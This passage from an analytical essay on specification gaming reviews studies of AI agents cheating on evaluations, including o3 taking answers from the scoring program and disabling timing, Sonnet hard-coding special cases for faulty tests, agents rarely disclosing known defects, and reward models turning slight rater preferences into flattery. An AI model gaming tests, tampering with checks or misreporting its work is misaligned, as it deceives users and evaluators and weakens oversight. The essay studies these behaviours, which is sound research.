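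METR's definition of cheating also covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. An agent can exploit a bug while obeying every written instruction, but using a disallowed strategy violates the request. The difference may not matter for estimating a time horizon, because neither kind of run shows that the model can do the work. But the combined count doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol did each. Rerunning the same tasks with the known shortcuts closed, as Cursor did, would at least replace the guess about honest ability with a measurement.

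## Misunderstanding, forgetting and knowing violation

An agent that deletes a failing test may have mistaken it for an obsolete one, lost track of a much earlier instruction to leave the tests alone, or understood what the user wanted and deleted the test anyway. The edited files and the score look the same in each case. One could therefore add a criterion about the system itself, that it games a task only if it could tell what people wanted and acted otherwise.

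If the definition included this criterion, it would exclude the best-known example, the CoastRunners agent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented or how people meant it to play, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. Nor could the evolved circuit that picked up radio waves. Language models can describe the behaviour their designers want and explain why a shortcut would be wrong, yet METR found that they often take it.

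Whether a system knows the user's intent therefore can't define gaming, but it can separate cases by what might prevent them. A clearer description of the task should correct a misunderstanding, and a reminder should help a system that forgot a rule. Neither gives new information to a system that already knows what the user wants.

### What o3 did, and what it said

METR ran OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks in software development and AI research. It found gaming in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually included gaming.

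In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, and the scorer compared the routine's output with a correct answer. The routine searched the functions of the running scoring program, found the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the true running time. The comment at the top of the code described all this.

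The gap between the two collections may have several causes. On RE-Bench the agent could read the whole scoring function, which may have helped it find workarounds, and the tasks may have been harder. The evaluators also searched the RE-Bench runs more thoroughly. They read every run in the three groups of tasks where high scores had exposed gaming, and found many failed attempts. For HCAST they relied on another model to flag suspicious runs, so the true ratio could be smaller than 43.

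After o3 produced one plan to game a task, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did match what the user wanted. METR acknowledges that models may treat some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task calls for hacking.

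People who attempted the same tasks had a cash incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who gamed a task as the models did. This counts against the idea that the instructions were unclear, because if they had been, people would also have taken the shortcuts in good faith. The comparison is weaker evidence about honesty, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them used these.

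### Which warnings work

If o3 had misunderstood the task, clearer instructions should have helped. METR tested this by asking o3 to speed up a fine-tuning script without changing the model it produces. This was the task on which o1-preview had faked the training. METR tried four additions to the prompt, ran each 20 times, and counted how often o3's first reply contained a plan to game the task.

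A participant in an AI safety course run by BlueDot later repeated the experiment on a slightly different version of the task. A language model judged whether each run was a genuine attempt. The table gives the results of both experiments.

| Addition to the prompt | Experiment | Runs in which o3 gamed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the task in the intended way; do not cheat; do not reward hack (separate additions) | METR | A majority, with almost no effect from the instructions |
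| The work will help scientists and have real consequences | METR | 14 of 20 |
| None | Replication | 10 of 10 |
| You can't just copy the reference model and must train your own | Replication | No improvement |
| Any attempt at cheating will result in disqualification | Replication | 3 of 10 |

The sentence about copying described the shortcut and prohibited it, but had no effect. The disqualification warning didn't specify which solutions would count as cheating, so o3 had to work that out for itself to obey it. In seven runs, it then tried real improvements to the script. This is better evidence that o3 could tell cheating from legitimate solutions than its ten "no" answers, because here the distinction affected what it did.

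The replication is small, though, and the BlueDot write-up describes it as a "lightweight evaluation." Its result also seems inconsistent with the earlier finding that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. The threat of a penalty may explain the difference, or o3 may have taken the word "disqualification" to mean the task was a contest with rules. Rewriting the task as a casual request from a colleague brought the gaming back.

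In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested added sentences on a larger sample and newer models, using the impossible LiveCodeBench puzzles from *ImpossibleBench*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. Every passing program contained a special case to satisfy the faulty test. Ghosh then ran Sonnet on the same 60 tasks with different sentences at the end of its standing instructions.

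| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating or test tampering | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

Sonnet still solved 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered puzzles under every wording, so the sentences did no visible harm to honest work.

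"This session is recorded" contains no information about what the user wants. If Sonnet had misunderstood the task, the sentence should have made little difference. It might have prompted Sonnet to read more carefully and notice that a test contradicted the written description, but the timing of the cheats is evidence against this. In 16 of the 55 cheats in the main experiment, the agent put the special case into its first version of the program, before it had run any test. Ghosh interprets this to mean that the agents saw the contradictory test and wrote code to fit it.

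Still, the direct prohibition worked best, so misunderstanding may have played some part. A user may want every test to pass, and a ban on special cases makes clear that they aren't an acceptable way to do it. Ghosh concludes that the data can't show whether the sentences worked by bringing a norm to mind or by making detection seem likely.

To test whether Sonnet would cheat where it expected nobody to look, Ghosh gave it an extra command tool and falsely told it the tool was private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the notice about recording and 24 when it had no notice. It wrote none of the four cheats with the private tool. This is only weak evidence against simple evasion, because the special case had to end up in the submitted program, where a reviewer could see it whichever tool Sonnet had used.

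Neither study explains why a plain prohibition nearly eliminated cheating by Sonnet but had almost no effect on o3. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, and Ghosh tested the added sentences mainly on Sonnet, with one wording of each.

### Knowing that a test is wrong

An agent can know that a test is defective without knowing whether the user would mind it working around the defect. Gomez's experiment, in which a reporting tool and a written policy together greatly reduced gaming, is relevant to both kinds of knowledge. Across 1,800 runs on problems with faulty tests, agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments 797 times, and 684 of those concerns identified the actual fault. Agents mentioned a concern in the submitted answer in only 213 runs, although any of them could have done so.

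Gomez concludes that the agents usually knew about the defect, but it is safer to say that they often knew and seldom told the user. The figures show that agents knew in fewer than half the runs, though an agent may notice a defect without writing about it. In two of the nine problems, the defect showed up only in the hidden tests, so an agent couldn't have found it by reading the files.

Access to the reporting tool changed that only partly. Agents used it in 16.4 percent of runs when they had the tool alone and in 26.4 percent when they also had the policy. They named the real fault in 153 of their 154 reports, and only two of the reports came from runs that also involved gaming.

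It is harder to say what the agents thought the user would accept. The policy explicitly forbade hard-coded answers and edited tests, and the prompt that came with the tool called reporting "always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that this combines a new option with an instruction to use it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from agents learning that the user objected. A single sentence against gaming, without the tool or the policy, lowered the rate only from 23.6 to 16.9 percent.

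The test edits also include many that hardly look like knowing violations. In the four main conditions, agents changed test files in 95 runs, and in 70 of those they also submitted a correct program. Some of those agents may have been trying to do what the user wanted, like the one that corrects the test about 1900.

### What exploiting a loophole requires

Research on people gives a more exact account of deliberately defeating an instruction's purpose while obeying its wording. In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) describe a mother who tells her child that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The child piles the toys on the bed. This is neither ordinary compliance nor refusal, and the child can still play with the toys.

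Bridgers and colleagues propose that people use loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but open refusal would have bad consequences. They surveyed 260 parents, who reported that 60 percent of their 425 children used loopholes or had done so in the past, typically from the age of five or six. In a second study, adults judged that a child who used a loophole would get into less trouble than one who disobeyed. The child can claim to have misunderstood, and the parent may find it funny.

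A longer study by Bridgers and a larger group, *Loopholes* (2025), developed the theory further. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, summarise it as four abilities. To exploit a loophole, an agent must:

1. represent its own goals;
2. infer the other party's goals;
3. recognise that the two conflict;
4. recognise that the instruction is ambiguous.

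The boat in CoastRunners had nothing like the last three. Somebody who honestly misreads a request lacks the second, because they are wrong about what the speaker wants. Bridgers and her co-authors doubt that machines have all four, and write in *Loopholes* that current machines don't wilfully misunderstand goals "any more than a bridge is lazy by virtue of falling down".

Choi and colleagues tested this by giving language models a goal and a request that conflicted with it. In one experiment, they told a model to keep as many gold rings, pencils or other objects as it could, but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some". Someone who asks for some rings usually wants more than one, so handing over only one exploits the loophole. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, handed over one object in 318 of 480 trials.

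Another experiment used rules with the form "A and B or C", which a reader can group in two ways. In a card game, for example, one grouping gave the model 10 points and the other 90. Each rule also appeared with the points swapped, so a model that always used the same grouping would gain nothing on average. The larger commercial models tended to choose whichever grouping paid more, but none did so consistently. A version with tax rules gave similar results.

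The researchers tested the second ability by separately asking the models what the other party wanted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | User wants more than one object | Opponent wants the model to score fewer points | Government wants the higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 38 |
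| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 39 |

The models understood the requests for objects and the card game. In the tax case, they often answered that the government would prefer people to pay less, sometimes citing the argument that high rates can reduce total revenue. A model that believes this has no reason to see a conflict in picking the lower tax. By the four-part account, it isn't exploiting a loophole, even if it gives the same answer as a model that is.

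These results show that models can exploit loopholes, not that they habitually do. The researchers supplied the conflicting goal, and a model that hands over one ring is arguably doing its best to obey both sets of instructions. The models also behaved less strategically than people do. Those that exploited the word "some" did so whether they had ten objects or ten thousand and whatever the objects cost, and whether the request came from a boss or a subordinate made no consistent difference.

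Most of the coding cases don't fit the account either, because they don't depend on an ambiguous request. No reading of "write a fast routine" covers taking the answer from the scoring program. When o3 did this, it satisfied the scorer but violated the request, so only the first three abilities are relevant.

### Two cases METR left open

In one task built around programming contests, agents often assumed that they had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour, but it wasn't sure that trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

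An agent that looks for answers it falsely believes exist may still be trying to cheat, like a student who tries to copy from a neighbour's blank exam paper. It depends on whether the agent thought the answers were worked examples it was free to use or the key the scorer would use to check its work. To find out, an experimenter could run the task once with a statement that no answers are available, and once with real answers in a file marked for the scorer only. An agent that had made an honest mistake should stop looking in the first version and leave the file alone in the second.

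Gomez describes a similar false belief in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The agents already had the secret string that the task asked for and could have submitted it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they continued the intrusion for days. This mistake about the scorer doesn't imply that they misunderstood what their evaluators would allow.

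The other unclear case involved a task that permitted only a few operations from PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. In many runs the models used forbidden operations. The scorer often didn't detect them, so those runs could earn very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break such rules to score higher or had forgotten them, and it left the task out of its results.

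Repeating the rule just before the agent writes its final code isn't enough to test whether the agent had forgotten it. If violations then stop, forgetting seems a likely explanation, but the reminder might instead have deterred the agent. In Ghosh's results, sentences that gave Sonnet no new information about the task also reduced its cheating.

A more informative test would add a second rule that is equally easy to forget but that the agent gains nothing by breaking. An agent that forgets should break both rules about equally often, so one that breaks only the first is probably responding to the score. The tester could also ask the agent to list the permitted operations halfway through the task. If it lists them correctly and then uses a forbidden one, forgetting is an unlikely explanation, although the agent might still not realise that the rule covers that operation.

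### What a model's own account is worth

When o3 answered that its plan didn't fit the user's intention, it could read both the task and the plan. Another model given the same text could probably have answered the same way. The ten answers therefore show that o3 could recognise the mismatch when asked, but not that it had recognised it when making the plan or that this affected its choice. Putting the same question to a model that hadn't written the plan would help to show whether o3 was reporting its past reasoning or making a fresh judgement.

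Reasoning from before the act is better evidence. METR built a classifier to look for gaming in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 past queries. The evaluators reviewed the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 others chosen at random. In the flagged cases, o3 had reasoned about gaming the task in much the same terms as in its visible output. This suggests that o3 didn't make up its open descriptions of its tricks afterwards.

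Some models have gone further and considered whether an act was allowed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cases in which a model asked itself whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* recounts an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, and then chose a different prohibited action.

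These are the clearest cases of knowing violation, but a search for such reasoning would miss many others. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, because it decides case by case whether to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40 percent of cases. Choi and colleagues add that even explicit reasoning may not faithfully describe what produced the behaviour.

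What models say about their cheating afterwards varies a good deal with the question they are asked. The models in the AISI evaluations attempted to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of runs. When the evaluators asked about prohibited or suspicious actions, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. In Ghosh's experiment, by contrast, the agents were asked for a final report on what they had changed and why, and they admitted the special case in all 55 cheats. One wrote that its program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input".

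Ghosh asked for a description, while AISI also asked for a judgement about the rules. A model can describe its code accurately and still think, or claim, that the code was acceptable. The agents' full disclosure in Ghosh's reports also doesn't mean they would have mentioned the special case unprompted. Before the request for a report, Sonnet had mentioned it in none of its 47 cheats and Opus in none of its 5. But both mostly wrote nothing to the user, so the omission isn't good evidence of concealment.

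Even a complete record of actions can leave the motive unclear. In three runs, Sonnet replaced the impossible test with a line that does nothing, ran the suite, and restored the test in its next step, so the final files contained no trace of the change. This could have been an attempt to hide tampering, but programmers also temporarily disable a broken test to check whether everything else works.

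## When there is no written specification

Almost every case so far involved a written test, scoring rule or instruction. But people also train models for tasks whose rules no one can state exactly, such as detecting cancer in a scan or choosing the sentence that best describes a photograph. It isn't obvious that these models have a specification to game.

### Examples in place of rules

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares a program that computes taxes with a system that captions photographs. Tax law fixes the right answer for every valid set of figures, so a program that gets 98 percent of returns right has a bug. Engineers can trace it by checking whether each part of the program gave the right output for its input.

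The captioning system, from earlier research, has three parts. A detector lists the objects in a photograph, a language model writes 500 plausible sentences from that list, and a ranker picks the sentence that best fits the picture. For one photograph, the system chose "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The language model had written an odd sentence from the words it received, and the ranker had picked it despite the weak evidence for a blender. All three parts did somewhat badly, and nobody had specified how much error each should tolerate from the others, so it is hard to attribute the mistake to one part. Fixing one part can even make the result worse. When the researchers corrected the detector's list for a picture of a teddy bear, the new caption included a person holding the bear, though the detector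 had never reported a person.

Kästner and colleagues see this as a difference of degree from ordinary software. Most ordinary specifications are informal, cover only part of the behaviour, or were never written. But engineers who disagree about a fault can in principle work out what a component should have done and write it down. This is much harder with captions, because people may disagree about whether even a single caption is right.

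In the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) asks of any supposedly correct model, "Correct with regard to what?" Developers of a model that looks for cancer in scans have a general description of the task and a collection of labelled scans, which he calls partial or implicit specifications, but no rule that gives the right answer for the next scan. They also expect some mistakes, so they wouldn't reject the model for misreading one scan, whereas a date function that returns one wrong date has a bug. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) likewise notes that an unexpected output in a single test doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug.

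Kästner recommends avoiding the phrase "model bug" and asking whether a model fits its purpose well enough. In Boehm's terms, he regards evaluating a model as validation, not verification. A model without a specification can't have an implementation defect, although the code that trains or runs it can, so half of the contrast with specification gaming disappears. The lack of specifications is still a problem in software engineering. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) says that the field still needs a systematic process for reasoning about what machine learning systems should do.

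### Testing without the right answer

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine the right output for a given input. A calendar can serve as the oracle for the date function. The oracle problem arises when testers have no oracle, and Zhang and colleagues describe machine learning as a particularly bad case of it. They cite an old remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs if the correct answers were known.

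Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, attribute the problem largely to randomness. A learned system can give different outputs for the same input, so testers can't specify the expected output. Kästner disagrees, because most trained models do return the same output for the same input. He attributes the problem to the missing specification. His explanation fits the captioning case better, since judges could disagree about whether a caption was good even if the system always produced the same one. A program can also be random and still have a clear specification, as a simulation of a fair die does.

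Testers have several substitutes for an oracle, and the usual one is the data. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) treats each example's label as the right answer, but warns that labels don't always represent the problem correctly. Suppose a model has to name the most prominent object in a photograph of a bucket of oranges. If the label is "bucket" and the model answers "oranges", the answer doesn't match the label, but it may be what the developers wanted.

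Another substitute is a pseudo-oracle, a second system built for the same task. Testers give both systems the same input and investigate when their outputs differ. Marijan and Gotlieb point out that the two systems can make the same mistake. This is a serious weakness if the mistake comes from the training data, since two assistants trained on similar human ratings may flatter people in the same way.

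Metamorphic testing checks how outputs should relate to one another, without requiring the tester to know any of them in advance. For the date function, the days from 28 February to 29 February 2024 plus the days from 29 February to 1 March must equal the days from 28 February to 1 March. If the function returns one for all three, the tester knows that something is wrong without looking up the correct values. A tester can apply the same idea to a language model by asking a factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions. If the model agrees with the user both times, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

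Seca separates two kinds of relation in such tests. Some are necessary properties of the algorithm, so a violation reveals a fault in the program. Others are properties that users expect, and a violation shows that the system does something different from what they want. For a language model, giving the same factual answer to people with different opinions is a relation of the second kind, because nothing in the training algorithm requires it. The test therefore recovers a small part of the purpose but doesn't supply a written specification.

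### What training supplies instead

Training always uses some measure of success, even if nobody can write down what the finished system should do. The most explicit measure is the loss function, a formula that scores each output against a target. Training adjusts the system to make that score as small as possible. Somebody chose the formula, and anyone with the code can read it, but it only sets the penalty for missing a target and doesn't measure whether the target was a good one.

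The formula can still reward something the developers didn't want. Seca describes image collections in which each photograph has a single label. A photograph labelled "beach wagon" usually also shows car wheels, and "car wheel" is another label in the collection. Under the usual formula, a model gets the best score by putting all its confidence in "beach wagon" and none in "car wheel". If the developers wanted a system that recognises what is in a picture, the formula gives the best score to a model that leaves out the wheels.

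Labelled data are a second candidate for the letter. Kästner retells what he calls an urban legend about a military project to detect tanks in photographs. The pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and the others on cloudy days, so the model learned to recognise the weather. It did well on held-out pictures from the same collection but failed in use. The story is a useful test case even if it never happened, because the labels were all correct and the model satisfied them while defeating their purpose. The case also meets all three conditions proposed earlier for gaming, yet Kästner classifies it as label leakage, an ordinary mistake in preparing data.

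When even labels are hard to get, developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model then serves as a measure of success that no one wrote and that is hard to interpret.

### From a slight preference to flattery

Suppose a company trains an assistant partly on conversations in which the user states a mistaken belief. Suppose also that raters compare a reply that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake, and choose the agreeing reply 55 times in 100. A common kind of reward model sets the gap between two replies' scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. The agreeing reply would then score higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

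Before this training, the assistant agrees with 20 percent of mistaken users, which is odds of one to four. Suppose each round of training multiplies those odds by 55/45. After 10 rounds the assistant agrees with 65 percent of mistaken users, and after 20 rounds with 93 percent. The rate rises past 55 percent because the reward model scores the agreeing reply higher every time, instead of rewarding the assistant for matching the raters' proportions. A slight preference among raters therefore becomes a nearly constant habit in the assistant. Developers can slow this down by penalising the model for moving too far from where it started, but the training still pushes it towards agreeing more.

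Some evidence suggests that real preferences lean this way. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (Parris, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants flattered users across a range of writing tasks, and human preference data tended to favour replies that matched the user's views over accurate ones. This supports the starting point and the outcome of the invented example, but it doesn't show that amplification of this kind connects them.

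The assistant in the example satisfied both the reward model and the raters, who really did prefer agreement. But a reply can satisfy the reward model without satisfying the raters. Suppose well-liked replies often began with thanks, and the reward model learned to give a high score to any reply that thanked the user five times. Raters would find such a reply ridiculous, so the developers could discover the fault by asking people to rate the assistant's new replies. New ratings wouldn't expose the flattery, because the same raters would still slightly prefer it. The developers could recognize it as a fault only by comparing the ratings with something else, such as whether the answers were true.

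### An argument that the distinction is empty

A sceptic can use these examples to argue that the distinction disappears when there is no written specification. The letter must be either whatever training reinforced or some text that people wrote.

If the specification is whatever training reinforced, then nearly everything a model has learned satisfies its letter, and any learned behaviour that people dislike counts as gaming. In a footnote, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* considers a version of this view. One could attribute an implicit reward function to every training process, including the early stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and then blame every undesired behaviour on a misspecified reward. The essay rejects this as unnatural and unhelpfully broad. This objection is a good reason to want a narrower definition, but it doesn't supply one. Kästner remarks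 that we could regard the learned model itself as a specification derived from data. That would be even less useful for defining gaming, because a model can't fail to match itself.

Requiring the letter of an objective to be written text would draw the line in an odd place. The captioning system and the cancer model would have no letter, so they couldn't game anything, while the boat in CoastRunners would stay in the category because programmers wrote the rule for its score. But if one developer wrote a formula by hand that awarded an extra 0.2 for agreeing with the user, and another obtained exactly the same scores from a reward model trained on ratings, their assistants would learn to flatter in the same way and for the same reason. It would be strange to say that only the first assistant had gamed its reward.

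The second half of the argument therefore shows that written text is too narrow a standard. The first half has a different weakness, which is that it assumes the training signal favours any behaviour that training produced. Training produces plenty of behaviour that scores poorly on the training objective. It produced the network that wrote the blender caption, so in that sense the mistake was learned. But the example captions came from people describing real pictures, and a caption that mentions a blender that isn't in the picture matches them poorly. The CoinRun agent also ran past the coin because of its training, and it earned no reward for doing so.

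### The training signal as the letter

We can therefore escape the sceptic's dilemma by treating the actual training signal, applied to the behaviour in question, as the letter, and what the developers would have wanted that signal to reward as the purpose. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* defines misspecified-reward exploitation in roughly this way. The definition sorts the main examples sensibly. The flattering reply scores well on the reward model, although developers who cared about accuracy wouldn't have wanted it to. The blender caption scores badly, so it is an ordinary failure.

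The two also respond differently to more training, so the distinction between them is not empty. In the invented example, further rounds on the same reward model make flattery more common, whereas further training on good captions should make imaginary blenders rarer, at least while the system is still improving.

Overfitting complicates the definition just given. Kästner describes how a cancer model can memorise its training pictures like a lookup table, so that it labels them perfectly but is useless on anyone else's. With more training, its score on the old pictures keeps rising while its accuracy on new ones falls. By that definition the model is gaming, because it satisfies the training labels but defeats their purpose. It also resembles the compiler in *SpecBench* that printed stored outputs. But overfitting is a routine problem with standard remedies, and few people who worry about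 gaming have it in mind.

One way to exclude the memorising model is to count the held-out data that developers use to choose between models as part of the objective's letter, even though the models don't train on it directly. The memorising model then fails to satisfy the letter, but the tank detector still passes because its held-out pictures had the same fault as its training pictures. It seems acceptable to count the detector as specification gaming, since it found a way of doing well on everything its developers measured. It did so without any cunning, but so did the evolved circuit that picked up radio waves.

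### What this answer costs

If the training signal takes the place of a written specification, a person can't identify gaming from behaviour alone. Imagine three assistants that each tell a user that a poor business plan is brilliant. One learned to do this because raters preferred praise. Another learned it without ratings, by imitating text in which people often congratulate each other. The third does it because the company that runs it told it to encourage customers. Only the first exploits a misspecified reward in the usual sense. The second might also count if we treat its loss function as a reward, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* advises against that broad reading.

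A tester outside the company could show that all three flatter people by asking each about the same plan twice, once as a user who loves it and once as a user who hates it. That test can't distinguish between the three causes. OpenAI could trace its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a particular reward because it could check how that reward scored different answers. Customers who noticed the goblins couldn't check this.

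The other problem is that the purpose may be unclear. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* relies on a true reward only "to the extent that" one can be well defined, and for a reward learned from ratings that extent may be small. Suppose one manager at the company wanted accurate answers, another wanted users to enjoy themselves and come back, and a third had never thought about users with mistaken beliefs. After a newspaper ridicules the assistant for flattery, all three may say that accuracy was always the aim. If they formed that aim only after seeing the result, then someone who calls the flattery specification gaming is saying little more than that the managers regret it.

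The lack of a written specification matters when undesired behaviour differs from desired behaviour only in degree. An assistant that softens a correction is polite and one that never corrects anybody is useless, but there may be no fact about where between them the developers wanted it to be. The lack doesn't matter when the purpose is obvious, as with a tank detector, which nobody would build to detect the weather.

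Developers can reduce the problem by writing down what they want before training starts. Written guidance for raters is useful evidence of what the company wanted. If the company told its raters to put accuracy before pleasantness, a 55 percent preference for agreeing with mistakes goes against what it had already said it wanted. If the guidance only told raters to choose the better reply, they may have done exactly as asked.

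The ratings are poor evidence of what anybody wanted. Parris argues that a single reward merges different kinds of dissatisfaction. He writes the reward as a weighted sum, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures one quality of a reply, such as its accuracy, format or tone. A reply can lose a comparison because it was false or because it was abrupt, and the reward doesn't record which. He proposes scoring each quality separately and protecting the score for admitting uncertainty, so that training can't trade honesty about doubt for smoother conversation. The proposal is untested, and Parris acknowledges that it may be wrong.

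The developers could test Parris's diagnosis of the flattery example by rewriting the corrections in a friendlier tone and collecting new ratings. If the preference for agreement disappeared, the raters had probably been objecting to the tone, and training had turned that objection into a habit of endorsing mistakes. If the preference remained, the raters liked to see users proved right. Parris treats the merging of complaints as a different failure from specification gaming because fixing it requires a new structure for the reward, not just a better statement of the objective. But a reward that merges complaints also fails to express what people wanted, so it seems better to treat merging as one way a gap can arise between an objective's letter and its purpose.

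### Requests that nobody tests

Once a model is in use, most of this training setup is no longer visible, and a user's request may come with no test to pass or score to raise. Suppose a researcher gives an assistant forty interviews with hospital patients and asks for a summary of their main complaints. The assistant reads only the first five and writes a fluent page about "the patients".

Kästner observes that people who prompt a language model describe what they want in ordinary language and hope the model understands their intention. The result is also hard to check. Developers can measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer, but he doubts that this is much use when many different answers would be acceptable, as with summaries. The alternative is to have people judge each new output. Seca reports an argument that the end user is the only possible oracle (the judge of whether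 an output is correct) for a machine-learning system.

If so, the user's opinion might serve as the letter. In the exchange with Byrnes, Kei tentatively suggested that the closest thing to a measure in an ordinary request is whether the person thinks the model did what they wanted. The purpose would then be whether the model really did it. A model games the request if it makes the person believe the work was done without doing it. This describes the problem with the summary of five interviews, which leaves the researcher thinking she knows what forty patients said. It also fits the agent that deleted a test and reported success.

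An undisguised shortcut therefore isn't gaming. If the assistant adds that it read only the first five interviews, the researcher has the same inadequate page, but she knows the work is unfinished and can ask for the rest. It seems right to call this an incomplete job, and that distinction explains why disclosure still mattered in the coding experiments even when the files were the same.

The consequence is harder to accept when the request states a measure. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes an example in which a user asks for a haiku about nature and explains that its syllables and nature-related words will determine the score. The reply begins with the word "tree" five times and ends with "leaf" five times. It games the stated score, because it has the right number of syllables and many nature-related words. But it doesn't game the user's belief, because nobody who read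 it would think they had received a real poem. The user's belief can therefore serve as the measure when there is no other, but it shouldn't replace a measure that exists.

It is also too broad. Suppose the file was damaged and the assistant received only five interviews, with no sign that any were missing. Its summary would mislead the researcher just as thoroughly. Any convincing mistake satisfies the user's belief while defeating the purpose of the request, so excluding honest errors requires a further condition. One possible condition is that the model learned to produce such summaries because they convince people. Raters who can't check a summary against forty interviews may well prefer a confident one to one with acknowledged gaps. Parris similarly distinguishes reducing failure from reducing its visible signs, and warns that an apparent improvement may be only the latter.

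The measure also varies with the reader. A doctor who had conducted the interviews would notice that the summary omitted the most common complaint, but a new colleague would not, so the same summary would count as ordinary failure for the doctor and gaming for the colleague. Using a typical reader's belief instead would require someone to decide who is typical, and the measure would no longer be the opinion of the person who made the request.

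Approval is easier to measure than belief because many services let users rate a reply as good or bad, and a company that trains on those ratings turns approval into an explicit score. But users can approve of a reply without believing it. Someone who asks for frank comments on a business plan and receives only praise may suspect the praise is hollow, enjoy it anyway, and rate the reply as good. The model hasn't gamed this user's belief, because the user wasn't deceived. Whether it has gamed their approval depends on whether they wanted the frank comments they asked for or the encouragement they rated as good.

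Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, so a conversation can have a written specification, but somebody still has to interpret it. For example, an assistant with a rule against insincere praise could make only true, favourable remarks about a bad plan and leave out its fatal flaw. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how one reads "insincere". The user's request for a repair was also open to interpretation, and general rules meant to cover every possible conversation are much more so.

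### Four answers on the same cases

There are at least four positions on how to treat the distinction between gaming and ordinary failure when there is no written specification. The first keeps the distinction and defines gaming relative to the training signal. The second is stricter and counts behaviour as gaming only where somebody has set a check for the task, such as a test suite or a score. Under the third, a system is gaming if it knowingly departed from what people wanted, whether or not it satisfied a literal objective. The fourth drops the distinction and refers only to unwanted behaviour. The table applies the first three positions to six cases, assuming that the developers of the flattering assistant wanted accuracy.

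| Case | Measured against the training signal | Only where a check exists | Knowing departure from intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery learned from ratings | Gaming | Not gaming in a conversation nobody scores | Gaming if the model could tell that the user wanted the truth |
| Tank detector that learned the weather | Gaming | Gaming, with the held-out pictures as the check | Not gaming |
| Caption about a blender that isn't there | Ordinary failure | Ordinary failure | Ordinary failure |
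| Hard-coded answers to a user's tests | Depends on what training rewarded | Gaming | Gaming if the agent knew that the user wanted working code |
| Summary of five interviews passed off as forty | Depends on what training rewarded | Not gaming | Gaming if the model knew what it had left out |
| The same summary with the shortcut disclosed | Depends on what training rewarded | Not gaming | A knowing departure, but an open one |

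The blender is the only case that every definition classifies the same way. The training-signal definition best explains flattery, the case that the other definitions handle worst, but it leaves half of the table undecided without access to the training records. A user with a test suite can apply the definition that requires a check without knowing anything about training. Under that definition, however, an assistant can't game an ordinary conversation, and a company could eliminate gaming by getting rid of all its tests.

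These two positions conflict less than they appear to, because one describes how a model was trained and the other describes how it handles its current task. The flattering assistant gamed its ratings during training, but it isn't gaming a check when it flatters a user who doesn't rate its answers.

Most users would want to hear about knowing departure, and it is the only one of the three that covers the deceptive summary without needing a score. But it excludes the tank detector and the boat, and it requires evidence of what the model knew, which is often weak. It also covers the disclosed shortcut, so anyone who thinks disclosure should exempt the shortcut has to add concealment as a condition.

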